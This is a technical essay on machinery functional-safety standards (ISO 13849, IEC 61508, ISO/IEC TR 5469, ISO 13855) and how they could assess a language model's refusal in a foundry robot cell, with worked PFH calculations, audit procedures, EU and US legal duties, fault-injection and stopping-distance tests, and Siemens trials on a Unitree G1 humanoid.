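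ISO 13849-1 caps the MTTFD of a channel at 100 years in most designs. The single channel in the last example has an MTTFD of 230 years, so it would count as 100 years. Its PFH would be 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ instead of 5 × 10⁻⁷, which would make it PL c rather than PL d. Hauke and colleagues explain that the cap prevents component reliability from counting for too much relative to structure and testing.

*Diagnostic coverage* (DC) is the share of dangerous failures that automatic checks detect. The standard uses typical values of 60%, 90% and 99%. Detection counts only if the machine then reaches a safe state in time, so if a check finds a welded contactor, something else has to cut the power. The check must also run often enough. For contactors, Hauke and colleagues report a minimum of once a month for PL e and once a year for PL d with two channels.

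The *category* describes the structure and how it behaves when something breaks.

| Category | Structure | Effect of a single fault | Highest PL |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Can defeat the function | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried parts | Can defeat the function, but is less likely | c |
| 2 | One channel with regular automatic tests | Can defeat the function until the next test | d |
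| 3 | Usually two channels, with some faults detected | Does not defeat the function, but undetected faults can build up | e |
| 4 | Usually two channels, with high diagnostic coverage | Does not defeat the function, nor does a build-up of undetected faults | e |

A language model's refusal fits none of these categories well. It does not qualify for Category 1 because complex electronics such as microprocessors do not count as well-tried components. Two models on the same computer would not normally qualify for Category 3, since one hardware fault could stop both. Category 2 requires testing the safety function at least 100 times as often as demands occur, or testing it on each demand quickly enough to prevent the harm. A correct refusal in a test shows only that the model refuses that instruction, even though such tests could easily be run every few minutes. By comparison, a contactor that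 opens in a test will very probably open on the next demand.

### An emergency stop worked through

Ding and colleagues reproduce a 2023 Siemens calculation for an emergency stop with a safety controller and two contactors. The calculation divides the stop function into three subsystems and adds their PFH values, because the stop fails if any one of them fails.

| Subsystem | What it contains | PFH under ISO 13849-1 | PFH under IEC 62061 |
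|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Emergency stop button | 9.06 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Evaluation | Safety controller with its input and output modules | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Reaction | Two contactors | 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ | 7.30 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.24 × 10⁻⁸ |

The evaluation figure is the sum of 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the controller, 1.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the input module and 2.00 × 10⁻⁹ for the output module. Detection and reaction are both Category 4, with diagnostic coverage of at least 99%.

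The total PFH under ISO 13849-1 corresponds to one dangerous failure in about 15,500 years of continuous operation. This value is below the lower limit of the PL e band, but it is rated PL e because there is no higher performance level. The PFH alone would fall in the SIL 4 band, but Siemens claims only SIL 3, the rating of each subsystem.

The last column comes from IEC 62061, a parallel standard that grades machinery controls by SIL. Its figure is five times higher for the same two contactors and almost eight times lower for the button. Both methods give the top machinery grade, so the disagreement has no practical consequence here. It suggests, though, that an assessor should rely on the band more than the exact figure, and should look harder at any function that only just qualifies for its band.

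The total also depends on which components the designer includes in the safety function. A person presses one emergency stop button at a time, and only some drives can reach anyone in a given place. The designer therefore counts one button, the logic and the drives that endanger a person at the worst location. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a machine with 20 emergency stop buttons and 50 drives, where only three drives are counted. If the designer counted every button and drive, the function could miss the required level.

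The probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) for a safety chain is calculated by adding the PFH values of all its links. In the walking-robot cell that Ding and colleagues built, balancing software replaces the contactors, and no PFH value is available for that software, so the cell's total PFH cannot be calculated.

### Why the red button may have the lower grade

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 required PL d with Category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. The 2025 edition replaces this with defaults for individual functions. In Part 2, which covers complete robot cells, an informative (non-binding) annex lists PL c or SIL 1 for the emergency stop, and PL d or SIL 2 for the protective stop, the speed limit and the enabling function, which allows movement only while someone holds a switch. These values come from an IBF Solutions article by Matthias Umbreit, who works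 on ISO's robotics committee. For the robot on its own, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025) has a binding annex of safety functions.

Umbreit gives no reason for the button's lower default, but the likely one is Leuze's point that a person has to press it. Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table* gives the same reason for not using the button as a safeguard, and rough arithmetic supports it. If staff test the button once a year and somebody presses it in time in half of all emergencies, a circuit at the upper limit of PL c has a 1.3% chance of being broken when needed, and the stop fails in 50.7% of emergencies. At the upper limit of PL d, these figures are 0.4% and 50.2%. The better circuit makes almost no difference because most of the failures happen when nobody presses the button in time.

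Hauke and colleagues argue against giving the emergency stop button too low an integrity level, because people need it most when a guard has failed or somebody has disabled the guard. This is a good reason to require an integrity level for the button, but meeting that level doesn't make people press it any sooner.

In practice, emergency stop buttons often exceed the default performance level because they share parts with other functions. The guillotine's emergency stop uses safety functions that already meet PL e, and Universal Robots has both stops on its own robots certified to PL d. But if the light curtain and the button act through the same two contactors and both contactors weld shut, neither the curtain nor the button can stop the machine.

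The default is also less strict when stated as SIL 1 than as PL c, because SIL 1 allows a PFH of up to 10⁻⁵, about three times the PL c limit.

The revision also gives calculations more weight. Before the revision was published, the controls manufacturer KEBA reported in *The new robotics standard ISO 10218* (2024) that robots could meet the minimum requirement with SIL 2 and a PFH below 4.43 × 10⁻⁷ instead of a Category 3 structure. KEBA asked whether this would lead to single-channel safety functions. If it does, errors in the failure data will matter more because no second channel will compensate for them.

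### What the figure leaves out

PFH covers random hardware failures, so the Siemens figure would be the same if the programmer had connected the button to the wrong output or the specification had omitted one of the drives. Hauke and colleagues give the example of two ordinary controllers in a two-channel design that fail together when the supply voltage surges. The common-cause allowance in the calculation is meant to reflect such events, but it is a general estimate and can't show whether this power supply needs surge protection.

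The standards deal with mistakes by requiring methods instead of rates. To claim PL d, a designer must achieve a PFH in the required band and follow the specification, review and test procedures for that level. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition requires a functional safety plan to organise this work, and that the edition's software chapter has no specific requirements for artificial intelligence.

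A probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) is easy to calculate for a language model's refusal, but it is nearly worthless because it covers only failures of the computer that runs the model. A PFH of 2 × 10⁻⁷ would put that hardware in the PL d band. The model could still agree to hand someone a hot casting while the computer was working perfectly, and the PFH would not include that failure. An assessor who sees a PFH for a refusal should ask which failures it includes.

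### Integrity levels for AI components

*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposes a separate grade for AI components, the "AI-SIL", which combines the ordinary SIL of the function with the complexity of the AI's task. A task is more complex when its inputs are more varied and its outputs are less fixed in advance. The AI-SIL determines which development and verification methods the designer should use. In the furnace cell, a model that reads free text and camera images would rank as far more complex than one that classifies a single temperature curve.

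ISO/IEC TR 5469, whose draft Egawa and Mariani described, sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing functional safety standards are sufficient for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and nobody has identified an adequate set of methods for Class III. A language model that judges open-ended instructions probably belongs in Class III unless its designers greatly narrow the task.

Both schemes grade the effort or the methods available, so neither gives a failure rate. A benchmark result can resemble one. For example, a model that wrongly accepts 0.5% of the unsafe instructions in a test set appears to have a PFD of 0.005, which is in the SIL 2 band.

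A model's error rate on a benchmark can't be converted to an integrity level using the PFD bands, because those bands apply only to functions needed at most once a year. If an operator gives one unsafe instruction a week, a 0.5% error rate means about 3 × 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, which is only PL a. The same model therefore gets a different level depending on how often people ask it for something dangerous, which a benchmark doesn't measure.

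The instructions also differ, because researchers choose benchmark questions to be varied or difficult, while the furnace operator's instructions come from his work. The error rate in service could therefore be higher or lower than on the benchmark. The earlier example of false reassurances shows how strongly the error rate depends on the mix of instructions.

The more basic objection is that a benchmark error does not begin at a particular moment, as a hardware failure does. A contactor works until it breaks, so it has a mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD), and testing it more often shortens the time it stays broken. A model that misjudges an instruction today would have misjudged it on the day of installation, so it has no MTTFD, and halving the test interval T does not halve its probability of failure on demand.

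Supporters of a numerical grade can fairly argue that a probability of failure on demand can cover failures not caused by wear. Engineers estimate such probabilities for human operators, and they could do the same for a model's refusals if testers sampled the unsafe instructions that occur in use. But the sample would have to be large. If a robot receives one unsafe instruction a week, PL d allows the model to accept no more than about one in 6,000 of them, and a few hundred benchmark questions are too few to distinguish that rate from one in 500.

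## Audits of the development process and the law behind them

Reliability calculations leave out mistakes in design and software, so assessors also examine how the developers worked. According to the technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), only a change to the design, the manufacturing process, the operating procedures or the documentation can eliminate a systematic failure. Assessors therefore look for mistakes in all four.

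The argument for auditing is indirect. Developers who write down what a function must do, test every requirement and have a colleague check the design will probably leave fewer mistakes than those who do none of this, but nobody can say how many fewer. An assessor can confirm that a review took place and read its minutes, but the reviewer may have missed the same gap as the designer. IEC 61508-3 (2010), the software part of IEC 61508, grades development techniques by how much protection the software needs against systematic failures.

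### A functional safety assessment, step by step

IEC 61508 calls the independent assessor's examination a *functional safety assessment*. The assessor can work in stages alongside the developers but must reach a judgement before the hazards are present, as the control-system maker Yokogawa explains in *Functional Safety Assessments*. In the furnace cell, that means before the arm first moves with people nearby.

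The table follows the cell's protective stop through the documents. The half-second limit is only an illustration.

| Document | Entry for the protective stop | What the assessor asks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard and risk analysis | The arm hits a person who walks into the cell | Did the analysts consider someone crawling under the beams? |
| Safety requirements | The arm is at rest 0.5 seconds after a beam breaks and stays still until reset; PL d | Does the entry give a trigger, an action, a time limit and a level? |
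| Design | Light curtain, safety controller, two contactors | Can this structure reach PL d? |
| Program | A routine opens both contactors when the curtain's signal drops | Did someone other than the programmer review it? |
| Test report | Stopping time at full speed with the heaviest casting | Does every requirement have a test and a result? |
| Change record | A heavier gripper since March | Did anyone repeat the stopping test? |

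*Traceability* means that the assessor can follow the links between these documents in both directions. Every hazard should lead to a requirement, every requirement to a part of the design, and every part to a test. A hazard with no requirement is a gap in protection. Every routine in the program should also trace back to a requirement. Checking this can reveal, for example, that a technician added a routine to switch off the curtain during cleaning, with no requirement or test for it.

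Assessors often work from templates. The CASS Scheme Association's software template (2023) is 74 pages long. Each row lists an item to evaluate, its purpose and the relevant clauses of IEC 61508, with columns for supporting documents and the assessor's comments. An early row covers the safety plan, which must include a strategy for buying, developing, testing and modifying software. The 61508 Association (2023), which coordinated the current version, reports that earlier templates had proved useful.

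IEC 61508-1 also sets how independent the assessor must be from the developers:

| SIL | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| 1 | Independent person |
| 2 | Independent person or independent department |
| 3 | Independent department or independent organisation |
| 4 | Independent organisation |

In the early phases, such as the hazard analysis, the minimum independence of the assessor depends on the possible consequences instead. An independent person or department is enough if the worst outcome is one death, but an independent organisation is required if very many people could die. Where the standard leaves a choice, the more independent option is appropriate if the developers have little experience with similar designs, the design is unusually complex, or the technology is new. All three conditions apply to a language model's refusal, so even at SIL 2 the assessor should come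 from at least a separate department.

A company can use its own specialists as an independent organisation if their management and resources are separate from those of the main development, according to the automation firm Omron in *Is there any correlation between the level of independence required*. Some companies have to hire outsiders even to find an independent person.

The chip maker NVIDIA runs an accredited inspection laboratory that examines robots built on its own computing platform. The robot maker then takes the laboratory's certificate to an outside body, such as TÜV Rheinland, for final certification. NVIDIA says one advantage is that its partners need not re-evaluate the platform from scratch. This saves a lot of repeated work, but the outside body may end up relying on NVIDIA's judgement of its own product. The outside body should ask how separate the laboratory is from the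 people who built the platform.

An assessment ends with a recommendation of acceptance, qualified acceptance or rejection. For example, an assessor might accept the cell with the heavier gripper on condition that the arm runs at reduced speed until someone has repeated the stopping test. The recommendation applies to the version the assessor examined.

### Where the trail breaks for a learned model

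An assessor can fill in the first two of the same documents for a refusal without much trouble. The hazard is that the robot hands someone a hot casting. The requirement could be that the robot refuses any instruction that would bring a casting hotter than 60 degrees within a person's reach. But no routine in the program carries out this requirement, so the assessor has nothing to trace it to.

The full text of TR 5469, which is identical in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), explains why. In machine learning, developers choose training data and a formula that scores the model's errors instead of writing a specification, so what they wanted is implicit in the whole collection of examples. TR 5469 gives the example of a safety goal of detecting all pedestrians on a road, which doesn't make clear whether anyone considered a person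 in a wheelchair. For the furnace cell, someone would have to decide whether holding a casting out for inspection counts as bringing it within reach.

Learned behaviours also can't be separated from one another. Engineers can test a fixed rule about hot castings by itself, but training a model on examples of hot castings may also change how it responds to cold castings or to a person near the workbench. Every correction is therefore a reason to repeat the tests for all other hazards.

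Much of the software around the model can still go through an ordinary audit. TR 5469 reviews the techniques in IEC 61508-3 and finds that most of them apply as usual to the libraries and machine code that run a model. Coding standards and code analysis are very difficult to apply to the model itself. For example, engineers normally limit complexity by counting lines of code or branches, but a neural network has hardly any branches, so the limit would have to be on its nodes, connections or layers. A large language model would probably exceed any useful limit of this kind. An assessor could therefore approve nearly all the software in the robot without examining the part that decides whether to refuse.

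The proposed substitute is to audit the data. An assessor would ask four questions about the test data, here applied to the hot casting:

- Does every hazard from the analysis appear in the data? There must be instructions to hand over hot castings.
- Do the data cover the reasonable variations? Operators may be abrupt, vague or falsely reassuring.
- Are there enough examples of each variation, and are they diverse enough?
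- Do the results stay the same when the input changes in a way that people would consider irrelevant, such as "pass me" instead of "hand me"?

A robot maker can answer these questions for its own test data, but usually not for the training data if it has bought access to a general-purpose model from another company. A full audit would have to include that supplier, which has little reason to open its training process to the maker of a furnace robot.

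Updates make auditing harder. IEC 61508-3 calls for developers to analyse the impact of a change and recheck the software modules it affects. When a supplier replaces a language model, the robot maker may not know what changed and cannot rule out a change in any part of the model's behaviour. TR 5469 suggests preparing a protocol that lists the events that could trigger a change of model and the action to take for each. The robot maker could keep a fixed version of the model on its own computer, or insist on running the complete set of safety tests before accepting a new one.

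Keeping one version indefinitely also has a drawback, because the model's refusals get worse if there is *data drift*. This occurs when the inputs in service move away from those in training, for example because the foundry introduces new products with names the model has never encountered. The maker would need to monitor for drift, and correcting it means changing the model.

### What IEC 61508 itself has on artificial intelligence

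*Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, summarises IEC 61508-3 as not recommending AI above SIL 1 and making no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. The standard's actual entry, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", is narrower. It covers AI that corrects faults in a running system, which a refusal does not do. An assessor might extend the entry to refusals by analogy, but the standard doesn't require it. Developers may still use a "not recommended" technique if they justify the choice and the assessor agrees.

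The entry therefore doesn't ban language models in safety functions, but it gives little help in assessing them. André Steimers and Thomas Bömer, of the German accident insurers' research institute, take a similar view in KAN's *Artificial intelligence in the context of functional safety*, written before TR 5469 came out. They found no usable information on AI in IEC 61508 and no plans to include any in the revision then under way.

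Their remark about the revision now looks out of date. TR 5469 notes that the entry on fault correction is under review for future editions, and the draft third edition defines AI terms. But that edition does not appear to be in force yet, since a reseller's page still listed the 2010 version of IEC 61508-5 as current in August 2026. Assessors are therefore working from a text older than any of the language models now in robots.

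### The grid in TR 5469

TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs developers but doesn't impose requirements. Its main tool is a grid that combines the three technology classes described earlier with six *usage levels*. The examples below apply the levels to the furnace cell.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | People rely on the model to refuse to hand over hot castings |
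| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but unable to make such decisions | A model looks for early signs of wear in the contactors |
| B1 | A development tool, for a function that can make decisions automatically | A model generates the program for the protective stop |
| B2 | A development tool, with no automatic decisions | A model suggests test cases to an engineer |
| C | Outside the safety function, with an indirect effect on it | A refusal provides extra protection that the safety argument does not need |
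| D | Outside the safety function, with no effect on it because of sufficient separation | A model on another computer writes shift reports |

A refusal that people rely on is clearly at level A1. Its class is harder to determine because TR 5469 doesn't classify language models. The report does work through one example at A1, a neural network that detects pedestrians in a car's camera images. It places the network in Class II because developers have methods for addressing the properties that matter, including whether a pedestrian's appearance can be specified, whether small disturbances change the output, and whether the car is operating in conditions like those in training.

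Class II is harder to justify for a refusal. People can usually agree whether a picture contains a pedestrian, so testers know the correct answer, but whether an instruction is unsafe depends on the state of the machine, what the operator means and what happens next. A model that judges open-ended instructions therefore most likely falls in the cell for A1 and Class III. The designers could argue for Class II if they restrict the model's task to recognising requests for a hand-over and use a thermometer to measure the temperature.

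Treating the refusal as extra protection moves it to level C, where a failed refusal would not make the risk unacceptable. But according to the grid, as of publication in January 2024, nobody knew of suitable methods for Class III technology at any level from A1 to C. Developers can use Class III technology with the ordinary concepts of functional safety only at level D.

The boundary between levels C and D is also debatable. One of the report's examples of level C is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act. A language model that plans the arm's movements could do this by sending the arm towards the walkway more often. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) places its system at level D because a conventional emergency shutdown works independently of it. But the system informs operators about gas leaks,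 and their response could affect how often the shutdown has to act, so a strict assessor might well choose level C.

Steimers and Bömer have two objections to the grid. The usage level ignores how dangerous the whole system is, so a refusal that prevents a bruise ends up in the same cell as one that prevents a death. The class depends on whether a technology complies with existing or future standards rather than on its features. Both objections seem right. The grid helps establish a model's role, but designers still need to set the required SIL or PL separately, and placing a refusal in Class II would not be evidence that it works.

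One can also misjudge a learned system's role. NVIDIA describes a safety concept for forklifts, inspected by TÜV Rheinland, in which cameras and a learned perception system check whether people are in a loading area. If the area is clear and the forklift is inside a trailer, a fixed program on a separate processor switches off the forklift's own safety system. Another component detects conditions such as failing lights and has the safety system switched back on. The fixed program makes the final decision, but it relies on the learned system to detect correctly that nobody is there. Under the definitions in TR 5469, the learned system would therefore seem to belong at A1. The same would apply to a language model in the furnace cell if a fixed rule blocked the arm whenever the model labeled an instruction "unsafe".

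From A1 to C, the grid also allows developers to train the model only before deployment. A refusal function that adapts to its operators while in service would therefore be outside the scheme.

### The status of TS 22440

ISO and IEC are turning the technical report into a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, which will contain requirements. A joint working group of AI and functional safety specialists is writing it. According to BSI, the British standards body, the project exists because the general functional safety standards do not comprehensively cover AI, which makes it hard for industries to adopt AI.

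The specification has three parts. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, the German project page for Part 1, describes requirements on properties, risk factors, processes, methods and architectures, to be used with the applicable functional safety standards. The requirements cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions around an AI system, and AI used to develop safety functions. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* describes Part 2 as guidance on the same subjects. Part 3 contains examples, and according to BSI it will also discuss in general terms how security threats can affect an AI system's safety and give details specific to machine learning.

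All of this was still in draft in 2026. The comment period for the committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the project page for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. The hydrogen paper also describes the specification as under development. An assessor can use the draft to anticipate what developers will have to document, but can't yet certify that a refusal complies with TS 22440 because it hasn't been published.

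### When European law requires an outside assessor

Standards are generally voluntary, but safety regulators use them as a basis for deciding what is reasonable (IEC, 2022). The law determines whether a manufacturer must bring in an outside assessor. In the European Union, the Machinery Regulation (Regulation 2023/1230) replaces the current Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027.

Manufacturers may assess most machines themselves under the Regulation. Part A of its Annex I lists the exceptions, which must be assessed by a *notified body*, an organisation that a member state has designated for this work. Two entries concern machine learning. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches ensuring safety functions". The other covers machinery with built-in systems of this kind, and the notified body assesses only those systems.

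The Regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is disputed whether the term covers a *frozen* model, one whose parameters no longer change after training. On the narrow reading, behaviour is self-evolving only if it continues to change in service. A manufacturer could then assess a frozen model's refusal without a notified body. The drafting history supports this reading, because the European Commission's 2021 proposal covered software ensuring safety functions, including AI systems in general, and the legislators replaced this with the narrower wording.

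On the broad reading, a model's behaviour has evolved through training, even if the training has ended. The Regulation's recitals give this reading some support, because they justify outside assessment partly by AI's opacity and dependence on data, which also apply to a frozen model.

The narrow reading fits the words better, since "self-evolving" suggests something that is still happening. But frozen parameters may not be enough to satisfy it. Some language-driven robots store operators' corrections and include them in later inputs to the model. If an operator writes "the castings from line 2 are always cool" and the robot keeps the note, its refusals can change even though the model's parameters do not. A manufacturer who relies on the narrow reading should be able to show that the robot has no such memory, or that it cannot affect the safety function.

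The Regulation also requires machines whose control systems have self-evolving behaviour or varying autonomy to stay within their defined task and movement space. It requires records of safety-related decisions and a log of safety software versions for five years after each upload. The version log would help an assessor establish which model was running when a refusal failed, if the manufacturer treats the model as safety software.

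The dispute over "self-evolving" also affects which systems count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. Under Article 6, an AI system that is a safety component of a regulated product is high-risk only if the law on that product requires a third-party assessment. If a frozen model does not need assessment by a notified body under the Machinery Regulation, its refusal function will generally not be high-risk under this rule.

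In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal, July 2026, cited in *ARC-2*, 2026). *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that the amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and, for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028. From January 2027 until August 2028, a notified body could have to assess a self-evolving safety function under machinery law before the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The negotiators also discussed whether machinery should meet AI requirements only through the Machinery Regulation, so manufacturers need to check the Act's amended Annex I to find out which law sets their duties.

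### The United States

American law has no general counterpart to the notified body for machinery. The main duty falls on employers, whom the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) requires to guard machines and keep the workplace free of recognised serious hazards. Robot makers often hire outside certifiers because customers or insurers want them to, but no federal rule requires outside certification of a language model's refusals.

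OSHA once required outside validation for a particular safety function. Its 1988 rule let employers use a light curtain to start the stroke of a mechanical power press if an OSHA-recognised organisation had validated the system. When OSHA reviewed the rule in 2004, no organisation had applied for recognition, so employers could not use the method. A legal requirement for independent assessment of refusals could have the same result if no assessor will do the work.

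*B11.Tr10—202x*, an entry in the catalogue of the European manufacturing research association EFFRA, lists a technical report on the functional safety of AI in machinery as a project of the American National Standards Institute.

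## Tests on the physical machine

Assessors also test the finished machine, because analysis on paper can't find mistakes made during installation. In the furnace cell, for example, an electrician could have connected the light curtain to the wrong terminal even if every document is correct.

*Validation* is the check that finished safety functions meet their specification. ISO 13849-2 describes how to do this for machinery controls by analysis and testing. BSI's *BS EN ISO 13849-2:2012* (2012) has clauses on the safety functions, their performance levels and categories, the environment and maintenance. According to ISO (2026), the draft third edition no longer contains most of these clauses, which have moved to the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1.

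TechOverflow's *ISO 13849 validation* (2026), a technical blog post, explains that ISO 13849-2 requires tests only where analysis is inconclusive, while IEC 62061 always requires them. The difference probably matters little in practice, since analysis can rarely show whether the cables are correct.

### Stops and restarts

The assessor presses each emergency stop button, opens each door and breaks the light curtain's beams at several heights, checking each time that the arm stops. The reliability calculation includes only one button, but the assessor has to test them all because any of them could be miswired.

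After each stop, the assessor tries to restart the arm in ways that should fail. The arm should not move when the stop button is released, when a start command is sent before the reset, or when the reset is pressed by itself. The assessor can also tape the reset button down, as a hurried operator might, and break the beams again. If the arm starts when the beams clear, the controller is accepting a jammed button as a deliberate reset.

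A language-driven robot needs an extra reset test. The operator may type "carry on" while the arm is stopped, and the software may store that command or keep retrying the model's last action. The assessor should check that neither the command nor the action takes effect at reset, when someone may still be beside the arm.

Mid-task interruptions also need testing. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, recommends choosing random points in a task at which to withdraw the robot's authorisation to act, then comparing its behaviour with an approved exit plan. In the furnace cell, this would reveal a refusal that leaves a hot casting hanging over the walkway. A tester would miss that problem by interrupting the arm only before it picked anything up.

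### Injecting faults

Pressing buttons shows that the stops work when nothing is broken. To check that they still work after a fault, testers cause faults on purpose (*fault injection*). Becker's *EN ISO 13849-1 validation* lists fault injection among the tests for a control system's category. The table shows how a tester might do this in the furnace cell.

| Fault | How the tester causes it | What should happen |
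|---|---|---|
| Broken wire | Disconnect one of the curtain's two signal wires | The arm stops |
| Short circuit | Connect the curtain's two channels to each other | The controller detects the short and stops the arm |
| Welded contactor | Hold one contactor closed, then break a beam | The other contactor cuts the power, and the arm cannot restart |
| Lost communication | Unplug the network cable to the safety controller | The arm stops within a set time |
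| Missing temperature | Unplug the thermometer, then ask for a casting | The robot does not hand it over |

The short circuit is dangerous because current from one channel can keep the other channel's input switched on after something interrupts the beams. The usual remedy is to send brief test pulses down the two channels at different times. If a pulse sent down one channel also appears on the other, the channels are shorted together.

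For Category 4, the tester also has to leave any undetected fault in place and add another.

Passing one of these fault-injection tests is strong evidence that a fixed circuit handles the injected fault, but not that it handles faults nobody thought to inject.

Withholding the temperature reading tests whether the robot refuses a hand-over. A few trials are enough if a fixed rule blocks hand-overs whenever no valid temperature arrives, but they prove little if the model makes the decision, because its answer can change with the wording of the request. The tester should record the motor commands as well as the replies.

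### Measuring the stop

A light curtain protects people only if it stands far enough from the arm. ISO 13855 sets the distance. Its 2010 edition uses this formula:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the curtain and the hazard. K is the speed at which a person approaches, and T is the total time from when a beam is broken until the machine stops. C allows for how far a hand can reach through the curtain before a beam detects it. For a curtain that detects objects of d millimetres, C is 8 × (d − 14) if d is at most 40.

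The approach speed K is 2,000 millimetres per second for a reaching hand and 1,600 for a walking person, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment. If the higher speed gives a distance of more than 500 millimetres, the designer may recalculate with the lower one, but the result must still be at least 500 millimetres.

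Testers measure T at full speed with the heaviest casting. They use the highest of ten measurements because roughly half of all stops would take longer than the average.

Suppose the slowest of ten stops takes 0.5 seconds and the light curtain detects objects at least 30 millimetres thick. The minimum distance between the curtain and the arm, S, is then 1,600 × 0.5 + 8 × (30 − 14), or 928 millimetres. If a heavier gripper lengthens the stop to 0.6 seconds, S rises to 1,088 millimetres. A curtain left at 928 millimetres would still stop the arm every time, but a person could reach the arm before it stopped.

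Stops also get slower without any deliberate change. Pilz (2026) lists brake wear, mechanical degradation and control faults among the causes. Pilz sells stopping-time measurements and so has an interest in recommending them, but the measurements are still useful because an operator is unlikely to notice an extra tenth of a second. Maintenance staff should therefore repeat the measurement in service, along with the *proof tests* for hidden faults such as a welded contactor.

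The 2024 edition of ISO 13855 replaces C with a reaching distance and a supplement, Z, for effects such as measurement error. DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026) applies the new formula to a camera system that monitors the space around a robot. With a T of 0.3 seconds, S is 973 millimetres if the system detects objects of 55 millimetres. At 70 millimetres, the system can't reliably detect an arm, and S rises to 1,450 millimetres. The coarser detection therefore adds about as much distance as another 0.3 seconds of stopping time would.

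### Why a balancing robot needs its power

After a stop, the furnace arm has its power off and its brakes on, which is easy to check, but a two-legged robot falls over without power. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*. A fail-passive machine is safe without energy or computation, so it stays safe if its computer crashes after the stop. A humanoid has to keep measuring its tilt and correcting its joints even to stand still, so it can fall on someone if a sensor, a motor or the balancing software fails after a successful stop.

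Stopping faster is not always safer, because a humanoid that brakes too hard tips over. If it has one foot in the air when the command arrives, it first has to put that foot down somewhere that will support it, so the stopping time depends on the point in the stride. Testers have to trigger stops throughout the stride and use the longest stopping time they measure.

Falls become more dangerous as robots get heavier. Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (90 kilograms), according to a Wall Street Journal report in Mint. The founder of Neura Robotics told the newspaper that his company's 176-pound robot collapses onto itself if it can't recover its balance. Dexmate puts the battery and electronics in a wheeled base to keep its robot from tipping over. The wheeled base looks much easier to certify, because it should stay upright without power.

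### The Siemens tests on a Unitree G1

In August 2026, Ding and colleagues at Siemens published a feasibility study that applies machinery safety methods to a humanoid robot. The robot, a Unitree G1, carries a one-inch cube between two workstations in a 3 by 1.5 metre space. A conveyor closes off most of the perimeter, and a light curtain covers the open side.

The light curtain and an emergency stop button send their signals to a safety-rated input module and controller. The controller passes the stop command to the robot over PROFIsafe, a safety protocol that works over ordinary wireless networks. The chain up to this point consists of certified components, and engineers can calculate its probability of dangerous failure per hour (PFH) with established methods.

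A software controller inside the robot receives the command and signals the balancing software to halt. The controller runs on the G1's ordinary onboard computer, which has no safety rating, and the balancing software has no PFH value.

The robot also has to stop if messages cease to arrive. PROFIsafe uses a *watchdog*, a timer that restarts with every valid message. In this cell, the robot halts if the timer reaches its limit of 192 milliseconds. Ding and colleagues tested this by cutting communication in four ways, with three trials of each:

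- switching off the wireless access point
- disconnecting an antenna
- disconnecting the network cable
- stopping the safety controller

In all twelve trials, the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds and did not fall.

These trials show that the watchdog works and that the G1 can halt upright without an outside command, but twelve trials are too few to establish how often it falls when stopping. A robot that fell in one stop out of ten would still have a 28% chance of passing all twelve.

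The four methods also test only one kind of failure, because each leaves the robot without valid messages. None of them disturbs the robot's own computer. The software controller on that computer also supervises the watchdog, so if the controller crashed, the robot might keep walking. An assessor should ask for a test that crashes the controller in mid-stride, with the robot on a safety line.

The full test plan has eight scenarios with 20 to 30 trials each, or at least ten if resources are short. In several of them, someone interrupts the light curtain or presses the emergency stop while the robot is walking or handling the cube. So far, Ding and colleagues have reported stop outcomes only for communication loss. They left these results to later work:

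- the rate of false stops
- availability over repeated stops and resets
- how many lost messages the watchdog tolerates
- the stopping distance at different speeds
- a PFH for the certified part of this particular cell

They do not claim a performance level for the complete robot.

### The distance for a walking robot

The study includes a table of how long each stage of a stop takes. Some of the values come from data sheets or settings and others from measurements.

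| Stage | Time in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Light curtain responds | 11 |
| Input module passes on the signal | 4 to 10 |
| Safety controller completes a program cycle | 15 to 40 |
| Wireless message reaches the robot | 30 to 39 typically, 192 at most |
| Robot processes the message | 5 to 20 |
| Robot comes to a balanced standstill | 300 to 1,000 |

Ding and colleagues give a worst-case total of about 1.1 seconds. A person walking at 1,600 millimetres per second covers 1.76 metres in that time, so S is 1.76 metres plus C. However, this total assumes that the wireless message takes its typical 39 milliseconds. If the message takes 192 milliseconds, which is its limit, the total is about 1.27 seconds and S is 2.04 metres plus C.

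An assessor should use the longer time, because the light curtain also has to protect a person who walks in just as communication fails. Messages usually arrive well within the limit, but when they stop, the watchdog may not act until the full 192 milliseconds have passed. Even 2.04 metres may be too little, because the slowest communication-loss trial took 1.3 seconds, slightly longer than the total time used to calculate that distance, although the trial did not involve the light curtain. Using 1.3 seconds gives 2.08 metres, and an assessor could reasonably ask for a further margin until there are more measurements.

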